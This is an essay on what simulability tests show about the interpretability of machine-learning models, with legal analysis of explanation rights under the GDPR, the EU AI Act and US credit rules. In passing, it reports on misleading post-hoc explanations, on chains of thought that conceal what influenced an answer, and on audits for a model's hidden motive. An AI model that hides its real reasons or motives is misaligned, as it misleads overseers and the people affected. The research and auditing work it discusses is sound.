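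Even if machine scores matched human scores perfectly, they would not show whether people who can predict a model make better use of it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues tested this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (first released in 2018, published in 2021). In four experiments, 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model.

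The model was a linear formula that used either two or eight features of the apartment. Participants saw either the formula with its weights (the "clear" version) or only the inputs and the predicted price. The versions made nearly identical predictions, so any difference in how people used them came from the presentation. In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, then saw its prediction and gave a final estimate of the price.

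People who saw the clear model with two features were best at guessing its predictions, but they did not follow its advice more closely than the others when that advice was good. The experiments also included unusual apartments that the model priced badly, such as one with one bedroom and three bathrooms, whose price it greatly overestimated. People who saw the clear model were worse at correcting the mistake than people who saw no formula.

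The second experiment used prices closer to those in the rest of the country, in case New York's had confused people. The third asked for the participant's own estimate first, so the researchers could measure how far the model's advice moved it. Again, they did not find that people relied more on the clear, small model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula gave people too much to take in and distracted them from the strange apartment. In the fourth experiment, they showed a message pointing out the unusual features, and the clear model's disadvantage disappeared.

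The result is less paradoxical than it sounds, because predicting a model's output and correcting it take different knowledge. To predict the model's price for the apartment with three bathrooms, a person needs to know that the model adds a lot for each bathroom. Correcting the price requires noticing that a small apartment with three bathrooms is odd and not worth that much, which takes knowledge about apartments that isn't in the formula. Seeing the formula may also have separately improved people's predictions and made them worse at catching errors, so the experiments don't show that the first effect caused the second.

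Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) compared prediction tasks with decision tasks in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI Systems*. Participants saw pictures of meals and an AI system's judgements of the meals' fat content, with explanations that gave either similar examples or general rules. In one experiment people predicted the system's judgement, and in another they made the judgement themselves with its help. Results on the prediction task did not predict results on the decision task. People's trust in the system and their preference for one kind of explanation also failed to predict them.

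Both studies used everyday topics and participants recruited online, so a trained auditor might be better at using predictions of a model's answers to correct its mistakes. Some jobs also consist largely of prediction. An engineer who wants to know which prompts a model will refuse can use a simulability result almost as it stands. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a model's diagnosis needs to know when the model is wrong, and a test for that has to include wrong diagnoses and count how many the doctor catches.

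## Why interpretability has no single definition

An engineer repairing a model and a doctor deciding whether to overrule it both want the model to be "interpretable", but they need to know different things. Researchers use the word for both needs and for several others, which is largely why Fernandes and colleagues called the term loosely defined.

Lipton gives an example of how far these needs can differ. Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that predicted a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients who also had asthma. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because they had received more aggressive treatment. But a hospital that used the predictions to decide whom to treat first would have given them less care, removing the reason for their low risk.

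"Asthma lowers the score" is true of this model and helps people predict its output. But the hospital can't judge from it whether the scores are safe to use, because that depends on why the patients survived.

### What the word applies to

Under some definitions, interpretability is a property of the model. *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) defines it as the ability to understand a model's structure and mechanisms, and ties it mainly to the model's form rather than its parameter values. By this definition, two networks with the same architecture are about equally interpretable. Wu and colleagues trained networks so that a short decision tree could imitate them, but this would make the networks little more interpretable under this definition, because the training changed only the weights.

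Other definitions make interpretability depend on the observer. *GFGE* (2026) defines it as the degree to which an observer can get a meaningful understanding from "an event, representation, model, or account". Under this definition, a model could be interpretable to a radiologist but not to a patient.

*Learning from learning machines* (2021) uses "interpretability" for what a model reveals about the world, such as cause and effect, and "explainability" for how the model works. By this definition, the pneumonia model would be interpretable if it led someone to discover the benefit of aggressive treatment. A perfect description of its calculations would not be enough, although the physics paper uses "interpretability" to mean something close to that.

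### Why people want it

Lipton traced the demand for interpretability to a mismatch between what developers train models to do and what people need from them. Training usually rewards correct predictions on past data, but people may also want to trust the model, learn about causes, use the model in new conditions, inform their own decisions or check that the model is fair.

Even "trust" has several meanings. If it means confidence that the model is accurate, a test of accuracy is enough, without an explanation. If it means willingness to hand over control, it also matters which cases the model gets wrong. Lipton pointed out that handing over control does little harm if the model fails only where people would fail too.

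Doshi-Velez and Kim similarly argued that people need explanations when the formal statement of a problem is incomplete. A system that sorts post by postal code needs no explanation, because the problem is well understood. But developers might train a clinical system to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will stick to the treatment, or be unable to write down everything that "fair" means for a loan model. "Interpretability" is a loose word largely because it stands for whatever the formal objective left out, which differs between systems.

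What counts as interpretable also depends on the audience. A regulator looking for bias needs to know the general pattern of a model's decisions, while a refused applicant needs the reasons for one decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim also expected that needs would vary with expertise and the time available. A doctor at a bedside has to understand an explanation quickly, but a scientist may have days to study it.

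### Transparency and explanation after the fact

Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which extracts useful information from a model after training. He divided transparency into three kinds:

- Simulatability, in his strict sense, means that a person can work through the whole model.
- Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning.
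- Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure. For a linear model, they can prove that training will reach a unique solution, but they have no such guarantee for deep networks.

A weight in a model can mislead even when its meaning seems intuitive. In a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age, infancy or weak immunity. A positive weight would mean that vaccination raises the model's predicted risk, but it would be a terrible reason to advise people against vaccination.

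*Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a survey of the field, treats the three kinds as nested levels, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This doesn't follow from Lipton's definitions. A formula with three inputs is easy to work through, but its parts have no intuitive meaning if nobody knows what the inputs stand for. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) describes a survey that measured simulatability and decomposability separately. Some questions asked people for a formula's output, and others asked how the formula behaves when one variable changes within a range.

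Large comparisons rarely include such tests. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 methods on 216 datasets and assigned each method to one of Lipton's three kinds, with decision trees under simulatability and linear regression under decomposability. Billa and colleagues used features such as the size of a tree as stand-ins for interpretability. They acknowledged that these measures are not comparable across different types of model, so their benchmark mainly evaluates predictive performance and doesn't show which model is the most interpretable.

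Scaffold-Maximizing Training and OPeX produce post-hoc explanations. Lipton thought that such explanations could be useful without showing how a model works, and noted that people's explanations of their own decisions may also be post-hoc. He also warned that explanations optimized to satisfy people may be plausible but misleading, as when a college attributes its admissions decisions to applicants' "leadership" while discriminating by race. He therefore asked researchers to state what a post-hoc explanation is for and to show that it serves that purpose. One such purpose is helping people predict the model, and a simulation gain is evidence only that an explanation does this.

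### Models built to be understood

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, reserves "interpretable" for models whose developers restricted their form so people can understand them directly. Such a model might use very few inputs, or its risk score might only rise as a certain input rises. Rudin didn't think one restriction would suit every field, and wrote that "there can never be a single definition".

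She argued that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the model completely, people could use the explanation and discard the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't be sure which cases those are.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. Suppose a model like this uses age and criminal history but not race. Both correlate with race in the data, so a rule that uses race could imitate the model fairly well. Like the bank's false income explanation, this rule would help people predict the model's outputs but be wrong about what causes them. Rudin proposed calling such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. That name would suit any explanation whose only evidence is a simulability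 score.

According to Rudin, COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and many judges may not know this. If COMPAS were a short list of rules, they could see the omission at once. A simulability test could also reveal their mistake, but only if the test cases varied the seriousness of the crime. Rudin reports that a three-rule model using age and past crimes is as accurate as COMPAS, so a court could replace the system with little loss of accuracy. However, a short list of rules can't replace a language model that answers open-ended questions, so people who depend on such a model need another way to predict its behavior.

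Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, describe a dilemma that follows from Rudin's argument, in which an explanation of a deep network seems to be either too complicated to use or false. One way out is to accept that a simplified account can give some understanding without being true, if people know where it goes wrong. People can't learn this from an average simulability score, though a breakdown of the errors by type of input could help.

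Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study a network's internal computations, often want more than a useful simplification. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes their work as a search for the one true algorithm behind a model's behaviour. It also notes doubts that this is feasible, and a shift towards judging explanations by how useful they are for specific purposes. Claude's claim that it adds by carrying digits does not describe the algorithm it uses, but the claim could still be useful to someone who only wants to predict the sums.

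### Who needs to understand, and how to test it

Zhou and Danks (2020) argue in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks* that intelligibility, their general term for such properties, is valuable only as far as it helps people achieve their goals. They distinguish three groups of people by those goals.

"Affectees" are people whom a system affects but who don't operate it. At most they can change the inputs, so they need to know which changes would have led to a different output. This knowledge doesn't have to match how the system works. Someone who knows that the output is $x^2 - y^2$ can work out what the output would have been for different inputs, without knowing whether the system squares both numbers and subtracts or multiplies $x - y$ by $x + y$.

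Users need to know what the system is for and when it works well enough. Engineers need to know the internal causes of its behavior, because they may have to change them. The groups depend on goals rather than job titles, so an engineer who only wants to know which prompts a model will refuse counts as a user.

Counterfactual simulation comes close to testing what people affected by a model's decisions need. But a good average score can hide a failure that matters to one of them, such as when a refused loan applicant believes the bank's misleading explanation about income.

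Doshi-Velez and Kim defined interpretability as the ability to explain or present something "in understandable terms to a human". They sorted tests into three grades by how closely they resemble real people doing real work:

- Application-grounded tests use the real task or part of it. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of explanations, with explanations written by people as an important baseline.
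- Human-grounded tests use simpler tasks, often with people who aren't experts. Forward and counterfactual simulation belong here.
- Functionally-grounded tests involve no people. They rely on a formal measure, such as how few inputs a model uses.

By this scheme, Hase and Bansal's tests with students were human-grounded. Replacing the students with a machine makes the test functionally-grounded, even if the task and explanations stay the same. Doshi-Velez and Kim considered functionally-grounded tests most suitable when experiments with people had already validated the type of model or measure. They also accepted such tests for early-stage methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. Scaffold-Maximizing Training was arguably at an early stage in 2022, but the evidence from people is still too mixed to treat machine simulators as validated.

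### Whether the concept is needed

In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that neural networks are already explainable. A network's output follows from its inputs, weights and operations, and listing them all explains the output, just as laws and initial conditions explain an event in physics. A longer list is harder to understand but is still an explanation.

Erasmus and colleagues define interpreting an explanation as turning it into a more understandable one. Suppose an explanation of a breast-scan classifier mentions a variable $v$. Someone who learns that $v$ stands for radiologically white tissue can rewrite the explanation in those words. Other interpretations approximate the original explanation or cover only one patient. A simulability test could check whether the new version makes the classifier easier to predict, preferably using the old version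 as the baseline, but it wouldn't check whether the new version follows from the old one.

Beisbart and Räz find this definition "rather stipulative". Computer scientists who want to make a network interpretable want to understand the network and its behaviour. They don't usually begin with an explanation that they need to simplify. The definition also makes explainability almost automatic, which is hard to reconcile with the effort researchers put into achieving it.

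In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) questioned whether the concept is necessary. According to Beisbart and Räz, she argues that the aims interpretability serves, such as justifying a model's use or finding discrimination, can all be described without the concept, so people should pursue them directly. When Arcuschin and colleagues audited loan decisions, they found the effect of religion without needing an explanation from the model, which supports her argument.

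Beisbart and Räz call Krishnan's conclusion "too quick" because understanding may be valuable for its own sake, and interpretability, like money, may be useful for many purposes. Erasmus and colleagues add that a clear definition can still be worth having even if there are other solutions.

The comparison with money is most convincing for unforeseen problems, because an explanation might mention an influence that no auditor had thought to test. But a simulability score is poor evidence that an explanation will do this, because the score covers only the cases tested. For a known problem, such as whether a loan model discriminates by religion, Krishnan's advice is better.

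The table shows how a simulability score relates to each of the main meanings.

| What "interpretable" means | Source | What simulability tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person can work through the model | Lipton | Whether people get the output right | Whether they could do the calculation |
| Each part has an intuitive meaning | Lipton | Nothing directly | What the parts mean |
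| People understand the training procedure | Lipton | Nothing | What retraining would produce |
| A post-hoc explanation is useful | Lipton | Usefulness for prediction | Every other use |
| Developers restricted the model's form | Rudin | How well people can predict the model | Whether they can see how it decides |
| Researchers have found the true algorithm | *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Whether a proposed algorithm fits the outputs tested | Which of several fitting algorithms the model uses |
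| People can understand what they are shown | Doshi-Velez and Kim | One simplified task, if people do the predicting | Performance in real work |
| Affectees know what would change the output | Zhou and Danks | Most of this, if the test changes the right inputs | Individual failures behind a good average |
| Users know what the system is for and when it works | Zhou and Danks | Prediction under the tested conditions | Whether the output is correct |
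| Engineers know the internal causes | Zhou and Danks | Very little | What to change in order to fix a fault |
| Someone has made an explanation easier to understand | Erasmus and colleagues | Whether the new version helps prediction more | Whether it agrees with the old one |

### Naming the task and the audience

Perhaps researchers don't need a single definition, as long as each claim names a task and an audience. Lipton similarly wrote that any claim about interpretability should fix a specific definition. Beisbart and Räz add that people can disagree about which kind of understanding matters most, but whether an explanation has provided a particular kind is a matter of fact. For example, Hong and Roth's finding that explanations barely helped 28 students predict GPT-4 doesn't depend on what "interpretability" means.

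A paper can define interpretability one way and measure something else. Corrêa de Araújo, de Almeida Maia and Pedrini (2025), in *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets*, describe simulatability as how easily a person can predict a model's output for new inputs. They say their work aims at interpretability because it aims to provide simulatability. But their experiments measured how well three models answered questions about images, such as where an object was. The results might help someone predict the models' mistakes, but testing simulatability would require asking people for predictions and counting how many were right.

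Doshi-Velez and Kim say that a claim should match its evaluation, so researchers who report a simulability score should say who made the predictions, what those people knew about the task and how long they had to study the explanations. They should also describe the test cases, including how they changed the inputs, and report how accurate the predictions were without explanations. If a machine made the predictions, they should limit the claim to that machine until a study links its scores to people's.

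For example, a paper could replace "GPT-4's explanations make it more interpretable" with "university students who read GPT-4's explanations correctly predicted its answers to follow-up yes/no questions 63.4% of the time, up from 61.4% without them". The second version is less impressive, but readers are unlikely to mistake it for a claim that the students knew when GPT-4 was wrong or how it reached its answers.

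Such narrow claims are hard to combine. If every study has its own task and audience, a hospital choosing an explanation method may find no study that fits its case. Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed building a large table with real tasks as rows, explanation methods as columns and performance on the task in each cell. Researchers could then look for factors that make tasks alike, such as time pressure, and use them to predict which methods would work on a new task. They acknowledged that this would be expensive because each cell requires an evaluation in a real application. They suggested using cheaper human-grounded experiments to test guesses about which factors matter. For example, a simulability study with people could test time pressure by giving one group ten seconds with each explanation and another ten minutes.

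## What may be claimed about deployed models

Claims about explanations tend to get stronger as they pass from researchers to the public. Researchers might find that a student model predicts the task model better after training on its explanations. The company that sells the explainer might then call the model interpretable, and a bank that uses the model might tell its customers that they can check its decisions. Each later claim sounds like a summary of the one before but needs further evidence. Fernandes and colleagues warned about this when they asked for caution over statements with "societal impacts".

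### From a test score to a promise

Suppose a bank's loan model uses only postcodes but comes with the explanation that it approves people with high incomes. The company that sold the model tested this explanation on 1,000 past applications. A simulator predicted 80% of the decisions correctly without the explanation and 95% with it. The company can truthfully report that the explanation raised this simulator's accuracy by 15 percentage points on applications like these.

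Its brochure instead calls the model interpretable and doesn't mention the simulator. A loan officer may therefore assume that the result applies to people like her, although nobody has tested loan officers. The brochure also implies that the model uses income, which the test didn't establish.

The bank then writes to refused applicants that their income was too low and that they can check the decision and object to it. They can do so only if they have the model's real reasons and someone at the bank has the power to reverse a wrong refusal, and the simulability score is not evidence of either.

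Suppose the model refused 500 of the 1,000 applicants, and 25 of the explanation's 50 wrong predictions were about people in this group. These 25 have high incomes, so they will notice that the letter doesn't fit them and may complain. The other 475 have low incomes, so they have no reason to doubt the letter. It is just as false for them, though, because the model ignored their income too. All 500 received a false reason, but the score counts only 25 of them as failures.

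The 475 applicants bear most of the harm. They may spend months trying to earn more before they apply again from the same address. They also lose the chance to object to the use of postcodes, which could be discriminatory if most people in the refused areas belong to one ethnic group. The bank may face complaints or a lawsuit if the real rule comes out. The company that wrote the brochure is the least likely to face consequences for the error, unless its contract with the bank makes it responsible.

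### When the explainer and the reader want different things

In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt and colleagues (2022) argued that post-hoc explanations serve people poorly when the party giving the explanation and the party receiving it have opposed interests. A bank that has refused a loan, for example, could lose money if its explanation reveals a questionable rule. An engineer who explains her own model in order to repair it has no such conflict, since a misleading explanation would waste her time. Different methods can explain the same decision differently, and there is usually no agreed correct explanation to compare them with. The company chooses the method, and the person who receives the explanation can rarely check it.

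If regulators required a minimum simulability score, the bank would have only slightly less choice. It couldn't use an explanation that predicts badly, but it could still pick the one least likely to cause trouble from those that predict well. The income explanation would be a good candidate.

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *"How do I fool you?"*, found that misleading explanations can lead people to trust a model they should not. At the bank, this affects loan officers as well as applicants. An officer who believes that the model bases its decisions on income has less reason to question a refusal, so the applicant may also lose the protection of a human check.

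### The right to an explanation under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what this information has to include.

A mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received, including a score, showed that she had very good credit.

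This explanation would have failed even a simple simulability test, since anyone who relied on it would have expected the operator to accept her. Prediction tests are good at catching such errors and much worse at catching an explanation like the bank's, which fits the decision but gives the wrong reason for it.

The Court of Justice held that the customer had a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the result the agency had sent her, the agency had to explain the difference. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court added that the Vienna court could accept an account of how far the result would have changed with different personal data.

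Such an account is close to counterfactual simulation. An explanation that helps someone predict decisions could therefore satisfy the Court, as long as it is right about how changes to that person's own data would affect the decision. The bank's letter fails this test because it implies that a higher income would have led to approval, which is false for every refused applicant who stays at the same address. The average score of 95% doesn't help the bank, because each applicant has a separate right to an explanation. The words "actually applied" also seem to rule out any reason that the model didn't use.

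The Vienna court had also asked whether the customer must be able to verify the explanation. Its expert thought she should receive the formula, the values the agency had assigned to her, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. She could then have run her own simulation test by applying the formula and comparing the results with the real scores.

The Court of Justice did not make the expert's list a requirement. It held that a company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a general rule that put trade secrets first. A company therefore can't avoid review by declaring its model secret, but a judge or an official may be the only person able to check the explanation. If so, the bank shouldn't tell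 applicants that they can check its decisions.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU's AI Act has further rules for "high-risk" systems. According to the law firm COBALT, these include systems used for recruitment or for assessing creditworthiness.

Article 13, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires a company that supplies such a system to make it transparent enough for the business using it to interpret its outputs and use them appropriately. The system must come with instructions that cover its intended purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, the instructions must also cover its performance for particular groups of people.

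Good results from a simulability test with loan officers would be some evidence that they can interpret the model's outputs. The supplier would still have to report accuracy separately, since officers can predict the outputs of a model that is often wrong. Article 13 gives the loan applicant nothing directly, because it requires the supplier to inform the bank.

Under Article 86 of the same text, an applicant seriously affected by a decision has the right to ask the business that made it for a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, so it can apply even if a loan officer makes the final decision. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right.

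Helping the applicant predict the model would not satisfy Article 86. She might predict its output perfectly without knowing whether the officer followed it or what else the officer considered. In *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), BEUC, a European consumer organization that campaigned for the right, argues that these explanations must enable consumers to challenge decisions effectively. That standard would be even harder to meet with a simulability score, because someone who can predict a refusal may still have no grounds for contesting it.

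Most of the AI Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the main rules for high-risk systems, including Article 13. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Article 86 is in another chapter, which the Omnibus did not postpone, so it has formally applied since August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. It is therefore unclear whether a refused applicant can use Article 86 before then.

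Older systems may be exempt from both articles for longer. Under the Omnibus, a high-risk system already on the market when the postponed rules start to apply becomes subject to the Act only once its design changes significantly. However, suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private bank that keeps its old model unchanged might therefore have no obligations to applicants under the AI Act, though it would still have duties under the GDPR.

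### Adverse-action notices in the United States

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give the applicant specific reasons in an adverse-action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, explained in two circulars how this duty applies to AI. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that lenders must still give specific reasons when a complex algorithm makes them hard to identify. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) added that lenders may not rely on the CFPB's sample list of reasons if those reasons don't accurately describe why they refused the applicant.

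The CFPB withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025. The National Consumer Law Center records the withdrawal in its online library, but its entry for the 2023 circular has no such note at the start. That suggests the 2023 circular still stands but doesn't prove it. Both circulars interpreted a duty that already existed, so withdrawing one did not abolish the duty.

The official commentary on the credit rules, as quoted by the trade association CDIA, is more specific. A lender must disclose the "actual reasons for denial", even if the applicant may not see how a factor relates to creditworthiness. An accurate reason can therefore meet this standard even if it does little to help the applicant predict other decisions. An applicant who learns that she was refused because of her postcode may not know which other postcodes the model refuses. "Insufficient income" would help her predict most of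 the bank's decisions, but it would not be the actual reason for any of them.

### Running the model again

The bank could give applicants better information without a trained explainer by changing one entry in a refused application and running the model again. It would find that raising the applicant's income never leads to approval, while changing the postcode sometimes does. This takes seconds, and the result applies to that applicant's own case.

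The method is more complicated when a model's rules are more complex. Suppose a model refuses anyone who has a certain postcode or large debts. If an applicant has both, the model will still refuse her when only one of them changes, so the bank would have to change both at once. With 20 entries, there are 190 pairs to try, and some entries have many possible values. If a language model reads a free-text application, there is no fixed list of entries to change.

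A trained explainer could suggest which changes to try, and the bank could run the model to check each suggestion before sending it to the applicant. The explainer's average score would then matter less, because a wrong suggestion would usually waste a few seconds of the bank's time rather than lose the applicant a loan. But these checks show only what the model would do. If a loan officer makes the final decision, the bank also has to explain what the officer did with the model's output.

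### A result belongs to one version

Developers often replace or update models that are already in use, and an explanation of the old version may not fit the new one. If people would make the same predictions from the same explanations, there is a limit to how much the score can change. Let $f_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $f_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the outputs of the two versions for input $x$. Then

$$\left|\text{Acc}_{\text{new}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{old}}\right| \le P_x\left[f_{\text{new}}(x) \neq f_{\text{old}}(x)\right]$$

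because a prediction can change from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, only where the outputs differ. If two versions of a loan model disagree on 8% of applications, explanations that predicted 90% of the old version's decisions will predict between 82% and 98% of the new one's. The bank can measure the 8% by running both versions on the same applications, so it can decide whether the possible loss is large enough to justify testing people again.

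This limit doesn't hold when a model writes its own explanations, because a new version may give the same answer but explain it differently. For example, an updated loan model might make the same decisions as before but stop mentioning applicants' debts in its chain of thought. People who had relied on those mentions to predict its decisions would then predict them less accurately.

Training can change how much a model's chain of thought reveals, as it did in Hase and Potts's experiments. So a company that tested people with one version's chains of thought would have to repeat the test with the next version's before making the same claim about them, even if the new version did better at the company's task.

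### Which claims the results support

The table lists some results from research on simulability and related tests, each with a claim it supports and a broader claim it doesn't.

| Result | Supported claim | Unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| With Fernandes and colleagues' trained explainer, students matched a film-review classifier 91.48% of the time, up from 81.72% | The explanations help this kind of student learn from 500 examples | People can understand the classifier |
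| In Hong and Roth's test, Mistral's reasoning helped a judge predict Qwen's answers almost as well as Qwen's own did | The reasoning contains information that is useful for predicting answers | The reasoning describes how Qwen in particular reached its answers |
| After Hase and Potts's training, the detection rate for influential hints rose from 12% to 87% on one dataset | The model's reasoning usually reveals the influence of this kind of hint | The model reports everything that influences it |
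| In Pres and colleagues' test, Llama's stated rules removed 81% of Gemini's errors | The rules help Gemini predict which borderline requests Llama refuses | Llama refuses the requests that it should refuse |
| Hong and Roth's volunteers were right 63.4% of the time with GPT-4's explanations and 61.4% without them | The explanations made little difference to these volunteers' accuracy | Users who feel more confident after reading an explanation can predict GPT-4 better |
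| In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people who saw a short formula were best at guessing a model's price estimates | Seeing a short formula can help people predict a simple model | People who see the formula will notice when the model is wrong |
| AI agents with descriptions of a model's activations found its hidden motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for agents without them | The descriptions can give auditors useful leads | A model has no hidden motive if an audit finds none |

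The unsupported claims may be true, but they need different tests.

### What a report should state

A company that publishes a simulability result for a deployed model should give enough detail for a reader to see what the result applies to. At a minimum, the report should state:

- Model version: which version the company tested, when it did so, and what has changed since. A result from January may not apply to a model that the company updated in March.
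- Explainer: which method and settings produced the explanations, and whether its training rewarded it for the score in the report. If the company tried several methods, it should report them all, because picking the best score afterwards exaggerates how good the method is.
- Simulator: who or what made the predictions. For people, this includes their experience with the task. For a machine, it includes whether the explainer trained with it.
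- Inputs: where the test cases came from and how the testers changed them. The bank's supplier would have to admit that it never changed income and postcode separately.
- Baseline: how accurate the simulator was without explanations, and what it could see in that condition. If the baseline simulator couldn't see the original decision but the other one could, some of the gain may have come from the decision instead of the explanation.
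- Leakage check: whether the simulator could recover the output from the explanation alone. A test with hidden class names should also include an explanation that reveals only the names.
- Human test: how many people took part, how much their accuracy improved, and the margin of error. If the company didn't test any people, the report should state this plainly.
- Intended use: what the company thinks people can safely do with the explanations. Helping loan officers anticipate the model's decisions is a different use from telling applicants why the bank refused them.

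For a credit or hiring system, the company should also report results separately for applicants the model accepted and those it refused. If the model accepts 90% of applicants, explanations could score 90% by predicting every acceptance and no refusals, even though the refused applicants most need an explanation.

### Whether the bar is too high

These demands could do harm if companies respond by giving fewer explanations. A human study takes time and money, and a small lender may decide it is safer to reveal as little as the law allows. BEUC points out that consumers who don't know the reasons for a decision can't challenge it when it is unfair or wrong.

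Even a partial explanation can be useful. If a letter mentions a missed payment, the applicant can check whether she missed it and, if she didn't, ask the bank to correct its records. She can do this without being able to predict the model, so a study of simulability would not be relevant. The Court of Justice also wanted information that the person could understand and use, and did not require a full technical account.

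A sensible compromise is to require more evidence for stronger claims and for claims that people could lose more by believing. A bad explanation of a film recommendation wastes only an evening, so a film service can reasonably publish explanations after a cheap test with a machine simulator, provided it doesn't claim more than the test found. A bank can also send a refused applicant an incomplete explanation if it has checked the reasons it gives and says there may be others. It needs much stronger evidence before telling her that she can check the decision herself.

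None of this justifies sending an explanation without checking whether it is true in the applicant's case. The income letter is worse than no letter, because an applicant who gets no reason knows she still needs to ask for one.
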